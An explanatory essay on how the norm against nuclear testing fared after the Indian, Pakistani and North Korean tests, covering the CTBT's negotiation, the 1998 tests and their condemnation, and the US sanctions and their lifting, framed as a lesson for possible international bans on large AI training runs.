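# How the norm against nuclear testing survived the Indian, Pakistani and North Korean tests, and what that suggests for bans on AI training runs

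## What was banned in 1996, and which states stayed outside?

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) forbids all nuclear explosions, whatever their size or purpose. The United Nations General Assembly adopted it on 10 September 1996, and it opened for signature two weeks later. It has not entered into force, but nuclear testing has nearly stopped. Robert Floyd, who heads the treaty's organisation in Vienna, counts more than 2,000 test explosions since 1945 and fewer than twelve in the last thirty years, according to *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, a Korea Times report on a General Assembly meeting of August 2026. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea are known to have set off nuclear test explosions since the treaty opened, and none of them had signed it.

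The testing norm is the shared expectation that no state will set off a nuclear test explosion, whether or not a treaty binds it. The CTBT is the fullest written statement of that expectation.

### The ban and how it is monitored

In Article I, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026), each party promises not to test a nuclear weapon by exploding it and not to set off "any other nuclear explosion". It must also prevent such explosions in places under its control, and it may not encourage or take part in anyone else's. The words "any other" rule out the "peaceful" explosions that several governments once studied for mining and earth-moving. According to the CTBTO's own summary, *The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, the treaty has no end date and allows no reservations.

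The treaty bans nuclear explosions of any size, a standard known as zero yield. Russia at first wanted to permit explosions equivalent to up to ten tons of TNT, Britain and France wanted to keep occasional tests of warhead safety, and China wanted to keep peaceful explosions. President Clinton backed zero yield in August 1995, and the other nuclear powers eventually accepted it. This account comes from *India and the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (Mistry, 1998), a detailed study of the negotiations. The treaty still allows weapons laboratories to run computer simulations and subcritical tests, in which chemical explosives compress nuclear material without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction.

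The negotiators limited the ban to explosions partly because outsiders can detect them. The treaty's worldwide network of stations, the International Monitoring System, records tremors in the ground and sound waves in the oceans and atmosphere, and samples the air for radioactive traces. *Что такое ДВЗЯИ*, an explainer in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, puts the planned network at 337 facilities, with more than 90 per cent in service. In 2006 the network identified North Korea's first test, which released less energy than a thousand tons of TNT. The arms-control analyst Krepon, in *The 1998 Indian and Pakistani Nuclear Tests*, counts that as a major success.

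Mistry judges that a zero-yield ban is the widest the monitoring network could verify, because enforcing a ban on subcritical tests would require watching test sites and research laboratories around the clock. The treaty provides for on-site inspections, but no state has to admit inspectors until the treaty is in force.

### The 44 states

Under Article XIV, the treaty enters into force 180 days after all 44 states named in an annex have ratified it. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva negotiated the treaty, and the 44 are its members that had nuclear power or research reactors, as Reaching Critical Will's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* explains. A reactor served as a rough sign that a state might be able to build a bomb.

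By Kommersant's count, 188 states have signed the treaty and 179 have ratified it, most recently Tonga in July 2026. Only 35 of the 44 states whose ratification is needed for the treaty to enter into force have ratified it. Of the other nine, the United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified. India, Pakistan and North Korea have done neither, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023.

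Most treaties are easier to bring into force. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, needed ratification by any 65 states. According to Mistry, most members of the Conference wanted a similarly flexible rule for the CTBT, and the stricter rule came from Britain, Russia and China, with support from Pakistan and Egypt. Krepon also names France. Supporters of the stricter rule argued publicly that a test ban has little value if it leaves out a state that could test, but Krepon thinks the nuclear powers wanted to delay the treaty's burdens for as long as possible by making others share them.

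Mexico's ambassador Antonio de Icaza, who moderated the talks on this clause, reported a warning from non-governmental organisations that a single state could hold up the treaty for reasons unrelated to testing. He said his government shared the concern, and that the delay might outlast the testing moratoria then in place (United Nations, *Disagreement Remains on Key Issues in Nuclear Test-Ban Talks*, 1996). Thirty years later, nine states are each holding up the treaty.

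The states that accepted the text knew about these weaknesses. According to IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026), an anniversary essay from an international physicians' movement against nuclear weapons, they accepted it mainly because a written legal norm could help to stigmatise testing. The CTBT does not bind states that have not joined, and its penalties, such as suspending a violator's rights as a member, apply only to members, so stigma was about the only pressure it could put on non-members.

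### The moratoria of the five

The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China (the five, from now on) had all stopped testing before the treaty opened for signature. Each did so by moratorium, a halt that a state declares for itself and can end when it chooses. Mistry dates the last Soviet test to October 1990, the last British test to November 1991 and the last American test to September 1992. France paused in the early 1990s, then carried out six more tests between September 1995 and January 1996. China kept testing during the negotiations and finished on 29 July 1996, eight weeks before the signing ceremony.

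In response to those last French and Chinese tests, Australia and several South Pacific states put trade sanctions on France, Japan cut its aid to China, and the General Assembly condemned the testing. No treaty then in force forbade either country to test underground. The reaction is decent evidence that a norm against testing existed before the CTBT.

Signing added a limited legal obligation. A signatory must not defeat a treaty's purpose while ratification is pending, unless it makes clear that it no longer intends to join. Before the General Assembly vote, Inter Press Service reported that all five nuclear-weapon states had pledged to sign and thereby keep their testing moratoria.

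The five are also the only states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises as nuclear-weapon states, which it defines as states that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Every other state can join only by giving up nuclear weapons. In return, the five promised to pursue an end to the arms race and, eventually, disarmament. Many other members understood the first step to be a test ban. India did not explode its first device until 1974, so, as Krepon points out, it could not join as a nuclear-weapon state. India, Pakistan and Israel all stayed out of the treaty.

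### Why India walked away

India had been asking for a test ban for longer than any other country. Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru called for a "standstill agreement" on testing in April 1954, after fallout from an American hydrogen bomb reached a Japanese fishing boat. Prakash Shah, India's representative at the UN, reminded reporters of this at a press briefing in August 1996 (United Nations, 1996). India joined the partial ban of 1963, which drove testing underground, and described its own 1974 test as a peaceful experiment. In 1993 it co-sponsored the resolution that called for the CTBT, and in September 1994 its ambassador told the Conference on Disarmament that countries "key" to a universal ban must be in it from the start. Mistry reasonably infers that India then expected to join.

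India's position changed in 1995. In May, the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty made it permanent without getting a dated commitment to disarm from the five nuclear-weapon states. India had opposed that treaty since the 1960s, arguing that all its duties fell on states without nuclear weapons, and Indian officials had not expected the extension to pass so easily. They brought this grievance to the CTBT negotiations, and by January 1996 India wanted the test ban tied to the elimination of all nuclear weapons within a fixed period. (Its ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, later said that a firm commitment would have been enough and that the exact timetable was negotiable.) Outlook India's *The scope of CTBT* reported at the time that India also wanted the word "explosion" removed from the text so that the ban would cover laboratory tests and simulation. The five refused both demands. They had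 settled much of the treaty's scope and verification in deals with one another, according to the Acronym Institute's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997).

On 20 June 1996 Ghose announced that India could not subscribe to the treaty. She said that India's neighbours were continuing their weapons programmes, and that India would accept no restraint on its own capability while others kept theirs. India had not given this reason before, and three months earlier it had told the same conference that it did not consider nuclear weapons essential to its security.

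India rejected the treaty on 20 June, eight days before the list of 44 states appeared, so the dates do not support the common claim that the 44-state rule caused its refusal. Ghose did object that day to any clause that would make the treaty wait for India. An earlier draft had tied entry into force to 37 states that hosted certain monitoring stations or laboratories. India withdrew its stations from the network on 26 June, which would have taken it off that list and let the treaty go ahead without it. Two days later, a new draft based the list on reactors instead, which put India back on it. Shah said afterwards that India would have stood aside and let the treaty pass if the clause had been dropped, so the rule seems to have led India to oppose the treaty rather than abstain.

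Accounts differ on India's deeper motive. RFE/RL (1996) reported that Stephen Ledogar, the American disarmament ambassador, called India insincere and said it was only protecting its option to build weapons. Krepon also discounts the stated reasons. He thinks Indian officials saw their options narrowing, first with a permanent Non-Proliferation Treaty, then a test ban, then probably a ban on producing bomb material, along with tighter export controls, while China's help to Pakistan went unpunished.

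Mistry gives more weight to domestic politics. India voted in April and May 1996, the nuclear option was popular, and the minority coalition that took office on 1 June could not risk looking weak. He believes a stronger government might have signed if the treaty had been ready in 1994 or 1995. India's statements in 1994 support Mistry's view that India had not settled on refusing. But the government was reportedly preparing a test in December 1995, before the election, which fits Krepon and Ledogar's account better. India probably always meant to keep the nuclear option open, and the events of 1995 and 1996 made it much harder to do so quietly.

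The Conference on Disarmament works by consensus, so India's objection blocked the text there. Australia took it to the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. The vote was 158 in favour and 3 against (India, Bhutan and Libya), with 5 abstentions, according to the roll call in the United Nations' *Comprehensive nuclear-test-ban treaty* (1996). India declared that it would "never sign this unequal Treaty, not now, not later", and twenty months later it carried out nuclear tests.

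### Pakistan and North Korea

Pakistan voted for the treaty but did not sign it, because its adherence depended on India's. Its ambassador, Munir Akram, had told the Conference that the CTBT was an "all or nothing" treaty, since no state could be expected to accept restraint while a rival kept the right to test. In August 1996 he said that Pakistan was ready to endorse the draft despite its faults, but would accept no unilateral obligations and would match any nuclear escalation by India (United Nations, *Many Countries, Despite Concerns, Could Accept Draft Test-Ban Treaty*, 1996).

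North Korea played almost no part in the argument. It joined the Conference on Disarmament on 17 June 1996, eleven days before the draft that tied entry into force to members with reactors, so it was on the list of 44. It did not vote in September and never signed. Unlike India and Pakistan, it belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1996 and had therefore promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, a difference that mattered later.

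India, Pakistan and North Korea are all newcomer states, meaning states that acquire a capability after those that first held it have agreed to restraint. India fits the definition less well, because it set off its 1974 explosion while the five original nuclear powers were still testing. But Krepon describes that device as closer to a physics experiment than to a usable bomb, and India tested its 1998 weapons after the five had stopped.

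### Banning an event

The CTBT is an event ban, meaning that it forbids an act but doesn't limit what a state may own. The arms-reduction treaties between the United States and Russia instead capped the number of weapons on each side. A state that exceeds a cap remains in breach until it dismantles something, whereas a state that tests once and then stops is immediately back in compliance, with its weapons and test data intact. This makes defiance easier to end, because the state doesn't have to disarm. The weakness is that the ban only constrains states that need to test. Mistry notes that a crude bomb of the Hiroshima type can be built without testing, but advanced designs cannot.

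Some proposals would apply an event ban to artificial intelligence by restricting training runs, the computations that produce AI models, which often take weeks or months on many chips. The size of a run is measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Ten thousand chips that each performed 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second would complete about 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in ninety days. A compute threshold is the number of FLOP above which a rule forbids or supervises a run. It resembles the American-Soviet treaty of 1974, which capped underground weapon tests at 150 kilotons, more than the CTBT, which set the limit at zero. If the leading AI states agreed on such a threshold and kept to it, a state outside the agreement might still eventually acquire the chips and skill for a larger run and carry it out openly. India, Pakistan and North Korea have done the equivalent with nuclear tests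 since 1996, and their cases may help show whether such a ban can survive states that develop the capability late and refuse to join.

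## What happened in May 1998, and on what ground were the tests condemned?

India tested first, on 11 May 1998. Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee, whose government had taken office less than two months earlier, announced that India had exploded three nuclear devices at Pokhran, in the desert near its border with Pakistan. He described them as a fission device, a low-yield device and a thermonuclear device, or hydrogen bomb, in which a fission explosion sets off fusion. On 13 May India announced two more explosions, each of less than one kiloton (a thousand tons of TNT). It cancelled a third planned for that day, largely for political reasons, and recovered the device. The United States had no warning, and according to the Congressional Research Service's *India-Pakistan Nuclear Tests and U.S. Response*, a November 1998 briefing for American legislators, Indian leaders had reportedly assured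 visiting American officials in April that no change in nuclear policy was imminent.

Pakistan followed on 28 May. Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif announced five tests in the Chagai Hills, near the Iranian border, and two days later his government claimed two more. Diamond's *India Conducts Nuclear Tests; Pakistan Follows Suit* reported at the time that the foreign secretary then corrected this later claim to one test.

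### What the instruments recorded

Seismologists can estimate the force of an underground explosion from the tremor it causes. In September 1998 the seismologist Terry Wallace published estimates for all four days of testing, and the Congressional Research Service compared them with the official claims.

| Date | Devices announced | Yield announced | Wallace's estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
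| 11 May (India) | 3 | 43, 12 and 0.2 kilotons | 10–15 kilotons in all, with no sign of more than one explosion |
| 13 May (India) | 2 | 0.5 and 0.2 kilotons | No signal, so at most 0.1–0.15 kilotons |
| 28 May (Pakistan) | 5 | 40–45 kilotons | 9–12 kilotons, from one explosion or just possibly two |
| 30 May (Pakistan) | 1 | 15–18 kilotons | 4–6 kilotons |

The Pakistani figures in the table come from Samar Mobarik Mand, who conducted the tests. Other official figures differed, and *Nuclear Testing*, a tutorial from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, gives Pakistan's declared yield for 30 May as 12 kilotons. Outside estimates for that day also differed, but all were well below what Pakistan claimed. An early seismic reading ranged from nothing detectable to one kiloton, and the CIA reportedly thought the yield was between one and five kilotons.

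Wallace's yield estimate for 11 May is roughly a fifth to a quarter of the 55 kilotons India announced. If he is right, the hydrogen bomb either failed or was something simpler, as an unnamed American official suggested that month. India's Atomic Energy Commission insisted that the device had a separate fusion stage, but NTI reports that many analysts believe the test failed. Krepon thought in 2008 that India might still want more tests to certify its thermonuclear designs.

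Nobody outside the two governments could confirm the number of devices, because explosions set off together produce a single signal. Pakistan at first claimed two or three tests on 28 May and soon raised the number to five, the same as India's total. American intelligence officials thought it had probably tested two. Krepon suspects that Pakistan may have inflated the count for political reasons.

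The stations did not detect India's tests of 13 May. When the Security Council later condemned those tests by date, it was in effect relying on India's word that they had happened. The failure to detect them made no difference in 1998, because India wanted the world to know. A state that kept quiet about tests of that size might have escaped notice.

### Why India tested then

Vajpayee explained India's tests in a letter to Clinton and the leaders of other major powers. He cited India's border dispute with a nuclear-armed China, China's transfers of nuclear technology to Pakistan, and Pakistan's support for insurgents in Kashmir, which both India and Pakistan claim. China called the accusations groundless. India had old reasons to worry about China, which had defeated it in a short war in 1962 and exploded a nuclear bomb two years later. But those reasons don't explain the timing of the tests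 very well, because relations had been improving since 1993, when the two countries agreed to reduce troops along their border. After Pakistan's tests, Vajpayee changed his emphasis and told reporters that Pakistan had forced India to take the path of nuclear deterrence.

The change of government is a better explanation. An earlier Indian government had reportedly dropped plans for a test in late 1995 after strong American pressure. Vajpayee's Hindu nationalist party, the BJP, had consistently pushed for testing, and in April 1998 his coalition promised in its published programme to "exercise the option to induct nuclear weapons". Mistry describes the tests as a break with the policy of previous governments, which had thought that being able to build weapons was enough protection.

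Domestic politics probably also contributed to India's decision to test. Vajpayee led an unwieldy coalition of thirteen parties, and his previous government, in 1996, had lasted thirteen days. Polls showed that a solid majority of Indians favoured testing. According to the Congressional Research Service, many analysts therefore thought that the BJP was trying to strengthen its hold on power. The minority governments between 1996 and 1998 were also weak and could have used the popularity, but they did not test. The BJP's long commitment to the bomb seems to explain why it did.

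The CTBT may have helped cause the tests. Krepon thinks Indian officials saw their nuclear options narrowing, and he notes the paradox that India had the most reason to test just as the world was moving towards a permanent end to testing. If he is right, the strengthening norm gave a state outside it a reason to test soon, before the political consequences grew worse. This can only have been a secondary pressure, because the treaty set no deadline for a state that refused to sign.

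### Why the offers to Pakistan failed

Clinton had about two weeks to dissuade Pakistan from testing. He sent his deputy secretary of state, Strobe Talbott, to Islamabad and said publicly that holding back would be "a great act of statesmanship". It is not clear what Talbott could offer Pakistan for leaving India's tests unanswered. The most widely reported possibility was a small concession by comparison, settling the dispute over F-16 fighter aircraft that the United States had failed to deliver after cutting off aid in 1990.

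India made it easier for Pakistan to refuse appeals not to test. On 18 May India's interior minister, L. K. Advani, suggested that the Indian tests had strengthened the country's position in Kashmir and warned Pakistan to "roll back its anti-India policy". Krepon believes that Advani meant to provoke a Pakistani test, so that India would not face international pressure alone.

Other governments gave Pakistan little reason to expect a reward for restraint. The leaders of the G8, the group of large industrial powers that then included Russia, met in Birmingham in mid-May. The United States could not persuade the others to do more than condemn India in a joint statement. China, Britain, France and Russia imposed no sanctions.

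Sharif called his decision to test "inevitable". The Congressional Research Service suggests that Pakistan may also have wanted to check that its weapons worked and prove it to India, and that it may have hoped for more sympathy as the second country to test. Pakistan had known since at least late 1995 that India could test at short notice, and it responded so quickly that it had probably been preparing for a long time. Each government had apparently been waiting for the other to go first. Pakistan had more to lose by going first because it depended more on foreign lenders.

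### From "deplored" to "condemns"

The Security Council responded to India on 14 May with a presidential statement, which its president reads out on behalf of all members and which carries less weight than a resolution. The Council deplored the tests as contrary to "the de facto moratorium" on nuclear testing, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Deplores Nuclear Tests Conducted by India* (1998). It was accusing India of breaking a halt that existed in practice rather than in law.

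On 29 May, at a meeting that lasted five minutes according to the United Nations record, the Council "strongly" deplored Pakistan's tests. Its statement, which Kyodo mislabelled a resolution in *Text of U.N. Security Council resolution on N-tests* (1998), again cited the de facto moratorium, this time against both countries. Pakistan tested again the next day. In the United Nations' *Secretary-General Calls on Pakistan to Join India in Declaring Moratorium* (1998), Kofi Annan expressed "profound dismay". India had already promised to stop testing, and in the Indian Embassy's *Statements on UN Security Council reaction to Pakistan nuclear tests* (1998) it said it was astonished that the Council was still urging it to stop.

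The foreign ministers of the five met in Geneva on 4 June. They condemned the tests and agreed on a long list of requests, set out in the United Nations' *Joint Communique on Indian and Pakistani Nuclear Tests by Five Permanent Members* (1998). India and Pakistan should:

- stop testing and join the CTBT "immediately and unconditionally";
- refrain from building or deploying nuclear weapons, and from testing or deploying missiles that could carry them;
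- produce no more fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs, and help to negotiate a treaty against producing it;
- confirm that they would not export weapons technology;
- talk to each other about the causes of their conflict, including Kashmir.

The ministers added that the tests did not make either country a nuclear-weapon state under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). On their own countries' disarmament, they only restated their existing commitment. Krepon sees China's influence in the list, because limits on India's missiles and fissile material would also have limited the nuclear forces India could build against China.

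Two days later, on 6 June 1998, the UN Security Council unanimously adopted *Security Council resolution 1172 (1998) on international peace and security*, sponsored by Costa Rica, Japan, Slovenia and Sweden. In it, the Council "condemns" the tests, a stronger word than it had used in its earlier statements and one that Gabon would have preferred to avoid. The Council "demands" that India and Pakistan refrain from further tests and, in weaker terms, "calls upon" them to end their weapons programmes and "urges" them to join the NPT and the CTBT without conditions. It also calls on all states not to test, in line with the CTBT, which many of them had not signed and which was not in force.

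Resolution 1172 contains no sanctions and does not mention Chapter VII, the part of the UN Charter under which the Council can impose measures binding on all member states. Its preamble does recall a 1992 Council statement that the spread of weapons of mass destruction threatens international peace and security. Such a finding can lead to action under Chapter VII, but the Council only declared itself ready to consider further steps. Sanctions had little chance, because Russia held a veto. Its ambassador, Sergey Lavrov, told the Council that the economic sanctions some countries had already imposed were unjustified, and pointed out that the resolution contained none (the United Nations' *Resolution 1172 (1998) Unanimously Adopted* (1998) summarises the debate).

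The Council's members could agree on refusing India and Pakistan the status they wanted as nuclear-weapon states. India had declared itself one after its tests. The Council repeated the position of the five recognized nuclear-weapon states that neither country could become one under the NPT. Canada's ambassador warned that if the official number rose to seven, other countries would want to join.

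The G8 foreign ministers met in London on 12 June, condemned the tests, and endorsed the Geneva communiqué and the resolution, according to the Acronym Institute's *India & Pakistan Nuclear Tests*. The United States also won their agreement to hold back international loans to the two countries, except for humanitarian projects.

In the debate of 6 June, no speaker accused India or Pakistan of breaking a treaty. Britain, speaking for the European Union, said they had acted against the will of the CTBT's 149 signatories, and Norway accused them of "clear defiance of international norms". New Zealand came closest to a legal charge. It argued that India and Pakistan were also bound by a duty to pursue nuclear disarmament, which the International Court of Justice had confirmed in 1996, and that testing was inconsistent with that duty.

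The ambassador of Costa Rica, one of the resolution's sponsors, admitted that the Council had never protested against earlier nuclear tests, for "reasons of global balance", and hoped that this would not become a precedent. Pakistan's ambassador, Ahmad Kamal, told the Council that its action lacked realism, legality and morality, and that its five permanent members were using the resolution to legitimise their own arsenals. India's Ministry of External Affairs, in *Official Spokesman's response to adoption of UN Security Council Resolution* (1998), called the resolution "coercive and unhelpful" and argued that non-proliferation was a global problem that the Council could not confine to one region.

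### The states that would not condemn

Condemnation was widespread but not universal. *The Status of Norms Against Nuclear Testing* (Bunn, 1999) gives the fullest account of the exceptions. George Bunn, a lawyer who had helped negotiate the NPT for the United States, lists the Arab League, the Organization of American States and a forum of Asian and Pacific governments among those that condemned the tests, along with more than three-quarters of the 61 members of the Conference on Disarmament.

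Some members of the Organization of the Islamic Conference, an association of Muslim states, refused to join the Conference on Disarmament's statement. Several said it should also have condemned the five nuclear-weapon states for failing to negotiate disarmament, as the NPT requires. Egypt and Iran led the refusal, and Bunn thinks they also objected to the statement's silence on Israel's undeclared nuclear weapons. Neither defended the tests. Before the Security Council, Egypt called them a setback for non-proliferation, and Iran urged India and Pakistan to commit to no more testing.

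The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of more than a hundred developing countries, held a summit in September 1998. Its leaders only "noted the complexities" that the tests had created, and they criticised the nuclear-weapon states for failing to disarm. They welcomed India's and Pakistan's promises not to test again, but they also refused to recognise either country as a nuclear-weapon state of any kind. The mild language is weak evidence of what the other members thought, because the movement decides by consensus and both India and Pakistan took part.

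In a recorded vote that December, the UN General Assembly deplored the tests by 118 votes to 9, with 33 abstentions. That was 40 fewer votes in favour than the CTBT had received two years earlier. Some governments that wanted a test ban were evidently unwilling to single out two developing countries for breaking it.

### Were India and Pakistan bound?

Bunn asked whether a rule against testing already applied to states that had joined neither the NPT nor the CTBT. He distinguished legally binding norms from politically binding ones. A legally binding norm comes from a treaty or from customary law, which grows out of what states generally do because they believe they must. A politically binding norm comes from a commitment that governments intend to keep but have not put into legal form, such as the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which the Cold War blocs agreed on general rules of conduct.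 A state that breaks a political commitment can still face condemnation, economic sanctions or the withdrawal of promises that others made in return.

Treaties already restricted nuclear testing by almost every state. The NPT forbade 181 countries to make nuclear devices, so they could not lawfully test any. The five recognized nuclear-weapon states and Israel had signed the CTBT and were therefore obliged not to defeat its purpose. That left India and Pakistan, and any legal duty on them not to test had to come from customary international law.

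A treaty can sometimes create customary law that binds states outside it. Bunn cites the American Law Institute, an influential body of lawyers, which accepts that even a state outside the UN must obey the Charter's ban on the use of force. Under the institute's test, the treaty must be open to states generally and widely accepted, and no significant number of important states may have rejected it. Bunn thinks the NPT and the CTBT met this test except that India and Pakistan, which "cannot be called unimportant states", had rejected both.

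Bunn points out that India argued in 1956 that nuclear tests violated "international law and international morality". In 1962 it helped lead the General Assembly to condemn all nuclear weapon tests in a resolution that Pakistan also voted for. India then used that resolution against China's first test in 1964 and against later tests by other nuclear powers. Bunn argues that even in 1974 India acknowledged a rule against weapon tests by describing its explosion as peaceful. In 1978 an Indian prime minister renounced even peaceful explosions, and India did not test again for twenty years.

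This record matters because a state can escape a developing custom by objecting early and consistently. India had promoted the norm against testing for four decades, so in Bunn's view its objections to the CTBT in 1996 came too late to release it. He considers the case against Pakistan weaker, though Pakistan had voted for several of the resolutions and had accused India of violating international norms in 1974.

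The argument exposes India's inconsistency well but is less convincing as law. Customary law requires a general practice, and until July 1996 at least one of the states most able to test was usually still testing. The practice of not testing was less than two years old when India broke it. The nuclear powers had not accepted the General Assembly's resolutions as law either. The United States and the Soviet Union abstained in 1962. When the Assembly deplored the French and Chinese tests in 1995, Britain, France and China voted against the resolution, and the United States and Pakistan abstained.

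Bunn himself reports the strongest evidence against a legal duty not to test. In September 1998 the members of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, passed a resolution that deplored the tests. In its preamble they noted that India and Pakistan were willing to make legal commitments not to test again, and stressed that the two countries needed to put those commitments "in legal form" by signing the CTBT. The members would hardly have needed to ask for a legal duty if one already existed. The General Assembly used almost the same language in December. India had taken a similar view on 31 May, when it offered to move towards a "de-jure formulation" of its promise to stop testing.

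Bunn suggests that many governments thought it unfair to accuse India and Pakistan of breaking the law less than two years after the last of many tests by the five nuclear-weapon states. He accepts that the evidence did not satisfy the agency's members, and he claims only that the norm was politically binding. That seems right, and it fits the Security Council's complaint, which cited a "de facto" moratorium.

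The Congressional Research Service was gloomier, writing that the tests had "shattered" the norm. Bunn answers that breaking a law doesn't prove that the law has no effect, and that a norm can survive an occasional violation if the violator suffers consequences. But with a political norm, each government decides what those consequences will be. In 1998, most governments responded only with words. Japan, Canada and a few others suspended aid, and the United States imposed the heaviest penalties because US law required the president to do so.

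## Why were the sanctions on India and Pakistan lifted so soon?

The Glenn Amendment, section 102(b) of the Arms Export Control Act, requires the president to impose a fixed set of sanctions on any non-nuclear-weapon state that explodes a nuclear device. President Clinton imposed them on India on 13 May 1998 and on Pakistan on 30 May. By December he had suspended most of the economic penalties, and President George W. Bush suspended the rest in September 2001.

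### How the Glenn Amendment worked

Congress passed the first version of the law in 1977 and a revised one in 1994, but no president had invoked the 1994 version before India tested. According to the Congressional Research Service's October 2001 briefing *Nuclear Sanctions*, the sanctions apply when the president finds that a non-nuclear-weapon state has received or detonated a nuclear explosive device. They also apply to any country that supplies such a state with a device. The definition of a device covers anything designed to release more nuclear energy than a pound of TNT would, so even a very small test would count.

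The amendment uses the Non-Proliferation Treaty's definition of a nuclear-weapon state, so American law treats India and Pakistan as non-nuclear-weapon states however many weapons they build. The five countries that meet the definition could test without facing these penalties, so the heaviest sanctions supporting the norm against testing applied only to newcomers.

*The Economic Impacts of the 1998 Sanctions on India and Pakistan* (Morrow and Carriere 1999) lists seven sanctions that the president had to impose. The table shows roughly what each one put at risk. The amounts come from the Congressional Research Service's November 1998 briefing, except the figure for Pakistan's International Monetary Fund (IMF) loan, which comes from Morrow and Carriere.

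| Required sanction | At stake for India | At stake for Pakistan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| End foreign aid, except food and humanitarian aid | $12 million in development aid and $9 million in housing loan guarantees | Almost nothing, because earlier laws had already stopped most aid |
| End arms sales and arms export licences | About $7 million in deliveries expected that year | Arms and other licensed exports, worth about $60 million in 1997 |
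| End military financing | None | None |
| Refuse government credit and guarantees | $500 million in projects at the Export-Import Bank and up to $300 million in investment guarantees | $88 million in wheat credits for 1998 and $350 million for 1999 |
| Oppose loans from international lenders | About $1 billion in World Bank loans, postponed within weeks | $1.2 billion still to come from an IMF loan |
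| Forbid American banks to lend to the government | $1.9 billion in loans under consideration | $700 million to $1 billion a year in borrowing |
| Forbid exports of certain goods with nuclear or military uses | About $7 million a year for the two countries together, with another $95 million in doubt | Included in India's figure |

In practice the sanctions had gaps. American officials counted polio prevention, family planning and some women's programmes as humanitarian, so about two-thirds of that year's development aid to India continued. Morrow and Carriere put the loss much higher, at $51.3 million, but that is almost exactly the whole aid programme planned for the year. The State Department repeatedly promised an executive order to stop bank lending, but it never came. Because the Indian government owned many of the country's banks, regulators struggled to decide which loans the law covered,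 and for six months American banks had to work out for themselves how to comply.

Congress had deliberately given the president no power to waive the sanctions. Leonard Weiss, Glenn's senior aide, traced this to 1981, when the United States needed Pakistan's help to back the Afghan guerrillas against the Soviet Union. Members of Congress feared that President Reagan would overlook a Pakistani nuclear test for the sake of that war.

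The president could delay the sanctions for up to thirty days of a congressional session, and in that time Congress could use a fast procedure to let him waive them. After India's first tests, the Clinton administration told Indian leaders that they could still avoid sanctions by promising not to test again or deploy weapons. India tested again two days later, and Clinton imposed the sanctions at once. He did not delay them for Pakistan either.

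The amendment also did not say how sanctions should end. A country could not undo a test, and nothing else it did would end the sanctions. Any relief required a new act of Congress. This suited a law meant to deter tests, but it left American diplomats with nothing to offer once a country had tested.

### What other governments did

Morrow and Carriere count fourteen countries that suspended aid, but only Japan's cuts were large. Japan cancelled $1.2 billion in development loans and $30 million in grants to India. It also suspended its loans to Pakistan, which had totaled $231 million in 1997–98, and cancelled about $55 million in grants. Germany put on hold $168 million in new aid to India, Sweden cancelled $119 million and Denmark froze $28 million. Canada suspended $9.8 million and Australia cancelled $2.6 million.

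Britain, France, Russia and China did not join the sanctions. The Congressional Research Service judged that the European powers and Russia preferred incentives to penalties, while China opposed sanctions as a general policy and saw itself as Pakistan's friend. The sanctions delayed the first flight of an Indian fighter aircraft that used American engines and flight controls, but Morrow and Carriere expected the disruption to be short because French and Russian arms makers were reportedly eager to replace the American suppliers.

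Britain, France and Russia did join the G8's June agreement to hold back international loans. The United States could not have stopped those loans alone, because it held less than 18 per cent of the votes at the IMF and the World Bank. Even the G7, which is the G8 without Russia, held only about 45 per cent, so it needed support from others, such as the Nordic countries. The two institutions rarely hold formal votes. Their managers do not put a loan forward if they learn that members with a majority of the votes oppose it.

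### How Congress and two presidents undid the sanctions

Congress first eased the sanctions to protect American wheat sales. Pakistan was the largest foreign buyer of American white wheat and paid for nearly all its American wheat using US government guarantees, which the Glenn Amendment now forbade. It planned to hold a tender in mid-July. On 9 July 1998 the Senate voted 98 to 0 to exempt farm credits, skipping the usual committee review, according to the Arms Control Association's *Confrontation and Retreat*. Clinton signed the Agriculture Export Relief Act (Public Law 105-194) on 14 July. Pakistan's tender for 365,000 tonnes closed the next day, and American farmers won it.

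The exemption for farm credits ran until the end of September 1999. The act also permanently exempted medicines and medical equipment, and it let American banks lend for fertiliser purchases.

An early draft of the wheat bill would have let the president waive other sanctions too, but Glenn had that part removed by threatening a filibuster. On 15 July, while Glenn was away from Washington training for a space shuttle flight, the Senate approved an amendment by Sam Brownback of Kansas to give the president a similar power.

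Six days later the administration eased the most damaging measure against Pakistan without waiting for the new power. Officials announced that the United States would no longer oppose talks between Pakistan and the IMF. The United States would still withhold its support in the final vote, as the Glenn Amendment required, but other members could approve the loan.

Brownback's amendment became law on 21 October 1998 as the India-Pakistan Relief Act, part of Public Law 105-277. It let the president waive the sanctions on aid, government credit, international loans and bank lending for one year, but kept the bans on arms sales and sensitive exports. On 7 November Clinton announced that he would use the waiver, citing Indian and Pakistani commitments on further testing, and he formally did so on 1 December. He restored American trade finance and bank lending for both countries, but waived the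 sanctions on international loans only for Pakistan's rescue package. In February 1999 the administration dropped its objections to World Bank loans to India.

Clinton also agreed to settle the dispute over the undelivered F-16s by giving Pakistan $325 million in cash and $140 million in goods. Pakistan had reportedly been offered this reward for not testing, yet received it after its tests.

In October 1999 Congress removed the time limit by allowing the president to waive all the Glenn sanctions on India and Pakistan indefinitely, under section 9001 of the defence appropriations act (Public Law 106-79). A waiver would lapse if the country tested again. The waiver power also extended to older laws that had restricted American aid to Pakistan since 1990. The Arms Control Association points out that Pakistan was in a better position under American non-proliferation law seventeen months after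 its tests than at any time since 1990.

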